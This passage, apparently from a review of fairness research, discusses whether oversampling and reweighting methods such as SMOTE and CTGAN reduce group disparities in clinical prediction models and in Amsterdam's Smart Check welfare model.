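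Individual studies show why the results are hard to combine. *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* tests a sampling method aimed at under-represented patients, using it to predict deaths in hospital and survival after breast cancer. In most cases, the method had the smallest disparities by race and age of the sampling methods compared. It reduced the disparity in recall for the smaller class by 15 to 24 percent relative to the original model. Because it targets particular groups, it is closer to cell balancing than to plain SMOTE.

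In *Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma*, the model with the lowest disparities combined two logistic regressions. One used a method that deletes records, and the other a variant of SMOTE that works near the class boundary. Because the model also relied on deleting records and combining models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of oversampling.

Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, report less favourable results from a harder test. They trained models to predict which patients with heart failure would die in hospital, using 43,663 stays in Boston or 23,566 at Stanford from 2016 to 2019, and tested them on 37,008 later stays at Stanford. They balanced racial and ethnic groups without regard to the outcome, using weights, copies, SMOTE or CTGAN, and gave the models no race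 column.

Some groups in the Boston data were tiny. It had 29,614 stays by white patients but only 45 by Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, and about six of those ended in death. Balancing these two groups by copying requires each of the 45 records to appear about 658 times.

No method consistently improved how well the models ranked patients within each group. Without augmentation, every model trained on the earlier Stanford data found fewer than 5 percent of the patients who died. With a threshold of 0.5, CTGAN raised recall by 4 to 13 points for some groups with logistic regression and a neural network. Copying and weighting raised recall by up to 3 points for some groups in logistic regressions trained on Boston data. These gains disappeared when Kumar and Rose tuned the threshold for accuracy. But in random forests trained on Stanford data, copying and weighting improved precision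 and recall by up to 15 points for some groups even with tuned thresholds.

Tuning for accuracy is a poor choice for this task because only about 5 percent of the patients died, so a model can be about 95 percent accurate while predicting that everyone will survive. An existing clinical formula was 93 to 96 percent accurate but identified none of the deaths. Tuning the threshold for recall or balanced accuracy would have made the experiment more informative about oversampling.

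In their simulations, group balancing helped only when the attributes predicted the outcome differently in the two groups. Weights, copies and SMOTE then improved the ranking for the under-represented group, while CTGAN helped much less. When the relationship was the same in both groups, every kind of augmentation only added noise. Adult may contain both patterns, since Chen and colleagues found that men's records also help to predict women's incomes.

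### Decisions about real people

Predictions on Adult are not used to decide real loans, so a researcher can count how many more high-earning women a model identifies but cannot tell whether a lender would follow the model's advice or whether the additional borrowers would benefit. ACSIncome has the same limitation.

Applied research on SMOTE has not filled this gap. Intharah and colleagues examined 289 randomly chosen applications, and in 47 percent the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient or a borrower. Of the 110 applications they read in full, six tested the model on data from another source, but none tested it prospectively or reported results from a deployed system. They also found no study elsewhere that compared real decisions made with and without SMOTE.

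One analysis used past records from a national surgical dataset of more than 1.8 million patients. The model trained on the natural class proportions had the highest net benefit, a measure that weighs correct warnings against false alarms.

A welfare project in Amsterdam offers some indirect evidence, although it used reweighting rather than oversampling. The City of Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check, which it describes in the Dutch government's register of algorithms. The model learned from past records and used 15 pieces of information to select benefit applications for an employee to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the city's attempt to make the model unbiased. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* that the attempt had failed.

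The available account of what went wrong is brief and comes from a newsletter, The Digital Speaker. According to its article *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. Later, despite corrections that included reweighting, it unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. Perhaps the new applicants differed from those in the past records, so weights that suited the old data overcorrected on the new. Ding and colleagues saw a similar failure when they moved corrected models from one state to another.
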